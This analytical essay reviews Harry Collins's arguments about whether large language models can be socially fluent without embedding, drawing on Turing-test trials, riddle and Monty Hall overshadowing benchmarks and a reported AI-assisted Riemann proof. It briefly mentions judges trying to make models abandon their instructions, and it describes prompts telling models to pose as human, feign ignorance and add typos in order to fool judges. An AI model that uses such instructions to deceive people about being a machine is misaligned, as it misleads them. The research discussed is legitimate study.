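| Much longer than five minutes | 5 or 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 5 minutes |
| Highly skilled judges | Students and paid volunteers | Non-experts, as Turing wanted | Paid volunteers who passed a quiz |
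| Judge and human player share a culture | Most clearly among the undergraduates | People from one university | US residents |
| Human player tries to seem human | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a bonus for success |
| Hard questions about context and broken language | Left to the judge | Left to the judge | Left to the judge |
| Judge chose the most successful machine as human | 73% at 5 minutes, 59% at 15 | 3% | 29% |

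The tests differed most from what Collins advised in their judges and questions. In San Diego, interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine, perhaps because the models had been trained on so much text about both. A judge following Collins's advice would have made up awkward sentences and checked whether the other party understood them.

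A trial can follow Turing very closely and still be easier than the test in Collins's forecast. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, argues that Turing's rules exclude trick questions about pronouns, such as who was defenceless when John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln. Proudfoot also worked on the New Zealand trial, which kept out people with a background in computer science or philosophy because Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines. Collins wants expert judges who ask questions of this kind about pronouns.

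For future work, Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more, expert interrogators, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Their 15-minute trial left out the undergraduates, who had been the better judges. No test in this series has given people who share a campus more time to question GPT-5.

Collins said that tricks would not count, and the persona may be one. A shy teenager who writes short messages has an excuse for revealing very little, as ELIZA's therapist did. Temtsin and colleagues make a similar complaint about the 2024 prompt, which told GPT-4 to be bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that superficial tricks can't be enough when the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. They are right that the persona does not explain everything, since the model still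 had to keep up an unscripted conversation.

But the prompt included guidance on seeming human that Collins expected a socially fluent machine to work out for itself. Without that guidance, the models did much worse. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that they can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Competent members of a group normally work this out without written directions.

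The researchers also gave the models recent news and, for the undergraduate games, the psychology department's course schedule, which makes it harder to interpret how well the models coped with a shared culture. Undergraduates could ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, and they caught the machines more often than the Prolific group did. But they did better with almost every type of question, so they may have been better judges in general. GPT-4.5 still beat their fellow students in 69% of games, so it had enough of the students' culture, some of it from the prompt, for a five-minute chat.

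### Understanding broken text and editing it

These conversations also provide indirect evidence about repair. People type carelessly in chat windows, and interrogators would soon identify a machine that kept misunderstanding them. Interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-5 and Llama in 15-minute conversations, so the models probably interpreted most of the careless typing correctly. If so, they did much better than the machines Collins described in 2021, which could not make satisfactory sense of damaged speech. But Jones and Bergen did not count the errors in the interrogators' messages or record how the models handled them, so the experiment does not measure repair.

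Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or when they tried standard ways of making a model abandon its instructions. Few of them did this, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the method worked or whether better judges happened to use it. This also differs from the problem Collins had in mind, which was recovering the message in a muttered or misspelled sentence. Random keystrokes contain no message, so the right response is to be puzzled.

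The editing test also requires restraint. A machine might recognize that "sossidges" means sausages and still spoil the note on the fridge by correcting it. A chat would never reveal this failure, because nobody in a chat has to return the other person's words with only the real mistakes removed.

Temtsin and colleagues and Rahimov and colleagues both told their models to include errors, and some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took a typo as a sign of a human. But producing a convincing typo requires some idea of how people write in general, not of what a particular writer intended, so it doesn't show that a model can recognize deliberate mistakes. To test whether an editor leaves deliberate mistakes alone, a judge would have to count the ones it removed separately from the real errors it missed. A single accuracy score could hide the fact that a machine that catches every real error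 also corrects the child's spelling.

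## How Collins explains large language models, and whether his argument survives

### An upbringing on the internet

By the end of 2023 Collins accepted that machines could write fluently. In the paper he submitted that December, which *AI & Society* published online in 2024, he says that LLMs come nearer to reproducing socialisation than any earlier AI. After decades of complaining that AI researchers had not noticed that their machines needed socialising, he now objected that LLMs get their socialisation from the wrong place, the internet.

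Collins asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his, but one had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. The list looked entirely convincing. He concluded that ChatGPT does not know what truth is, and he looked for the reason in how children grow up.

Collins "somewhat arbitrarily" divides human socialisation into three stages. Primary socialisation happens in the family or a small tribe, where a child acquires spoken language and moral concepts. Secondary socialisation happens at school and adds written language and some early technical ideas. Tertiary socialisation covers higher education, apprenticeships and specialised work. An LLM learns from written text, so Collins places its starting point most of the way through the second stage.

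He thinks the first stage teaches truth-telling because families are consistent. If a parent called the same object a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name things, and might never learn that the world is stable. Collins speculates that a child gets the basic idea of truth from hearing the same name for an object every time, and that a moral sense grows from there. He sees something similar in small groups of research scientists, who trust each other, restrict who can join, and cannot make progress unless they report honestly. The internet has no such boundaries. Nearly everyone who writes on it is fluent, so a model trained on all of it learns fluency, but the writers contradict each other on substance.

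Collins does not think consciousness would help a language model form a stable picture of the world. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet instead of a family. This child would be conscious, he argues, but would not form a stable picture either.

Collins offers this account of infancy as speculation, and it doesn't fit his own example very well. People online hardly disagree about the titles of his books, so conflicting opinions can't be the main reason ChatGPT got them wrong. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*: LLMs generate likely text and have no conception of truth and falsity. Collins could reply that a proper upbringing would have given them such a conception, but he would then have to show that nothing else can.

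After a model has learned from text, developers try to shape its answers. People rank them, and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers acting as surrogate parents. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which an early version answered a question about making a bomb and a later one refused. He also cites a report in *TIME* that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. He worries that whoever owns the company gets to choose the model's values.

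Collins regards training with human raters as a return to old-fashioned AI, in which people wrote the rules. The comparison is loose, because raters judge examples and the network generalises from them, much as a child does from being told off. Collins accepts that people also learn from correction, but says they already have the basic ideas of truth and consistency to support that learning.

The paper also proposes a way to embed a machine, although Collins had said in 2008 that nobody had any idea how. Someone could raise it in a family, as researchers once did with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects, and Collins thought future technology could do both.

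### The referee's objection

An anonymous referee, whom Collins calls α, thought the paper was outdated before it was published. The referee had tried a later version of ChatGPT and found no invented books. Collins printed his reply as the second part of the paper.

Collins answered that α might have asked a different question or just been lucky, and that a developer could fix this one example by checking titles against a list. He cited a *Financial Times* article from April 2024 about models that still produced gibberish, and asked what deeper mechanism, if any, had solved the problem. When α said that newer models updated themselves continually, Collins again asked how. He admitted that he was not up to date with the technology, but said he was qualified to comment as an expert on human knowledge, which AI was meant to reproduce.

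Collins's request for a mechanism is reasonable if the aim is to understand intelligence, but a forecast about what machines will be able to do can be wrong even if no one knows why.

Collins then compared himself with Dreyfus, who had wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Dreyfus thought grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while computers have to search a tree of possible moves that grows far too quickly. But computers won by searching only slightly further ahead and estimating the strength of each position. Collins says Dreyfus's mistake was useful because it helped people see that the winning machine did not play as a human does.

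Chess is an awkward precedent for Collins because his own Level III requires a machine to match human performance, but not by human means. If machines master language as they did chess, his forecast could be wrong even if he is right about how people become fluent.

Collins ends by defending his use of the word "never". He says outside critics should act as a "red team" against AI's builders, and that it is useful for them to argue that the builders will never manage one thing without doing another. He reasons that everyone will have learned something if the critics turn out to be wrong, which is a good reason to make bold claims but doesn't give readers a reason to believe them.

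### The fringe paper and the goats

Collins wrote his next paper, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, with Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University. The philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted it in February 2026. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new knowledge begins in conversation within small groups and only later appears in print. LLMs should therefore be reliable on settled questions and unreliable on new ones. In April 2025, for example, every model they tested denied that vaccines cause autism. Collins and Thorne plan to keep repeating the question in case American politics changes the text the models draw on.

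Collins and Thorne's example of unsettled knowledge is a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. Collins had sent it to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. One called it "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were incestuous, and the style was wrong in ways that they could sense but not easily define. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other, and that LLMs have no access to those conversations.

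But some of the clues are in print, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources. They report no trial in which an LLM judged the paper, so the example shows how physicists decide but not that an LLM would decide differently.

They tested LLMs on the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because box A still has its original one-in-three chance of holding the car, so box B now has a two-in-three chance.

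In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that it had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that someone had corrected it by hand.

But Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a serious problem for their theory, because ChatGPT had apparently applied the lesson of the glass doors to a case nobody had written about.

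In a new test, they set the Monty Hall game among a few survivors of an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 LLMs said yes. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the original choice, A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

Fourteen people answered the same question. Collins and Thorne discarded four replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all noticed the point of the story, that a goat might now be worth more than a car, although some got the probabilities wrong. One suggested switching to C, where the goat was already in view.

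The comparison was not quite fair. The people first heard the original puzzle and its solution, which gave them a reason to ask what the apocalypse had changed. The 20 LLMs came from about ten companies, and six were versions of ChatGPT, so their answers were not fully independent. "Switch" is also a defensible answer, because the survivors had agreed to play a game with the car as the prize. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, because even if all four discarded replies had ignored the apocalypse, ten of 14 people would have considered it, compared with none of the LLMs.

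Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases in which a model answers the familiar version of a question instead of the changed version it was given. They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. GPT-4o gave a cat a 50% chance of being alive after a day in a box with a nuclear isotope, although the cat in the question was already dead when it went in. When asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that held them both, it had the farmer make several trips.

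### Whether current models still fail

The April 2025 panel is now well out of date, but researchers found the same weakness in newer models in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version, as overshadowing would predict.

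*The Riddle Riddle* tested every model with extended reasoning switched off, which probably matters. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that models generally did better on counterintuitive probability problems when they reasoned step by step. Several still failed a disguised Monty Hall problem in which the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host, who can't tell it from the other, reveals the ordinary one. The host would always reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the special one, but only half the time if the contestant had picked the car. The odds are therefore two to one that the contestant already has the special sheep and should stay. The models that failed said to switch, which is the correct answer to the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) had tested eleven LLMs on 149 altered versions of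 25 famous puzzles and found that they also tended to give the original answers.

Another example began on social media in February 2026, when a user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that similarly ask for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The team deliberately kept questions that made a strong model fail, so these figures do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

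Wu and colleagues also found that once the distracting task was removed, models could often supply the fact they had missed, and that better instructions closed much of the gap without retraining. These findings support the idea of overshadowing but not Collins's explanation in terms of upbringing. If a model can supply the fact that a car has to be at the car wash, it has already learned this from text, and its error was in not using it.

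The strongest models have caught up with people on at least one test of this kind. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents more than 200 trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists later scores, from September, of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Because only nine people were tested, a three-point lead shows only that these models and people are about level. A correct answer to the apocalypse puzzle would prove little now, since the puzzle and its solution are in print.

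In June 2026 Collins, Thorne and two colleagues published a list of 13 kinds of LLM failure and traced most of them to how the models acquire information. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they argue that people learn from an early age when to admit uncertainty, whereas LLMs tend to answer even when they have no reliable basis.

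### Where the intelligence lies

Collins and Thorne conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans", meaning the people whose writing the models learn from. Farrell and colleagues hold a similar view. They compare LLMs to markets, bureaucracies and print, which let people use what others know. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants.

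If this means only that LLMs owe what they know to people, it's true, but it's also true of people. Collins himself says that a brain mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it. Nobody considers a physicist unintelligent because other physicists taught her.

Collins and Thorne also make a stronger claim, that LLMs seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and that they fail when a question is new to the written record. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, tests this claim. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next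 day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude could not have copied this proof, because mathematicians had been looking for one for 167 years. People contributed a great deal, since Claude learned its mathematics from human writing and Alpöge guided the approach. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The stronger claim is therefore false, at least for mathematics.

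Collins can reply that he and Thorne exempt what they call hypernormal science, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to such fields, and give molecular biology as an example. Collins had similarly seen no threat to his argument in AlphaZero's mastery of chess and Go. Mathematics arguably fits the exemption too, because it has fixed rules for what counts as a proof, and Lean enforces them mechanically.

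The exemption fits checking a proof better than finding one. Collins and Thorne say that hypernormal work is limited only by time and resources and doesn't need creativity, but mathematicians had no agreed procedure that would have produced this proof with more time. They also say that any field in which computers generate new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". If a machine's success is enough to make its field exempt, no success can count against their argument. To avoid this, they would need to list the exempt fields in advance.

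The proof is much less relevant to Collins's 2018 forecast, which was about social fluency, because a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still misjudge a joke.

### Three readings of the 2018 argument

There are three ways to read that forecast in the light of LLMs, and they have different consequences for its two claims.

| Reading | No fluency without embedding | Improving 2018 techniques will not embed a machine |
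|---|---|---|
| Fluency never needed embedding | False | May still be true |
| Text, feedback and mass use embed a machine | May still be true | False |
| Full social fluency is still missing | Not refuted | Not refuted |

On the first reading, language is like chess in that machines can master it without doing it the way humans do. Collins defined embedding as taking part in a society's life, and an LLM mostly reads about that life. If it is fluent anyway, taking part is just how humans become fluent. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why machines needed so much human text and feedback to become fluent, and why models in the San Diego Turing tests did much worse without written directions on how to seem human. This reading keeps Collins's standard unchanged, so it requires a machine to pass his demanding test, which is harder than the published trials.

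Collins's own work gives the second reading support. He had argued that people can learn a group's understandings through language alone, and he and Thorne now call the success of LLMs a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because neural networks come much closer to embedding themselves in society than earlier AI did. He also cannot easily say that LLMs are a new technique outside the forecast, since his 2024 paper puts them in the same category as deep learning. But it is hard to explain how learning from text counts as taking part in society. If any machine that becomes fluent from human text is embedded by definition, the first claim can never fail. The second reading keeps the standard for fluency but relaxes the standard for embedding. Collins rejects that change because he thinks proper socialisation starts in a small, trusting group.

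The third reading is closest to Collins's present view. He and Thorne say that the embedding is incomplete, and the 2018 claim did say "fully embedded". Someone who takes this position has to explain why interrogators could not tell GPT-5 from a person after 15 minutes. They can fairly answer, without changing the original standard, that the interrogators were not experts and rarely asked hard questions, and that a judge in a demanding test could ask one of the altered riddles.

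Some of Collins's later criticisms do change the standard he set in 2018. He asked then whether a machine could talk like a competent member of society. By 2026 he was also asking for a moral compass, an understanding of truth, and the judgement to dismiss a fringe physics paper. Most socially fluent people could not judge that paper, and a good liar is extremely fluent. Collins would say that a liar at least knows the difference between true and false. A machine's lack of that knowledge may be important, but it is a different failing from the one he forecast.

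The first two readings disagree mainly about what counts as embedding, and more Turing tests will not settle that. Collins and Thorne look forward to an experiment that might help, in which machines able to handle speech would go through something like human socialisation, in ways that would be unethical to try on children. If a model brought up in conversation coped with new social situations much better than one trained on text, that would be evidence that taking part matters. If it did no better, the first reading would look stronger.
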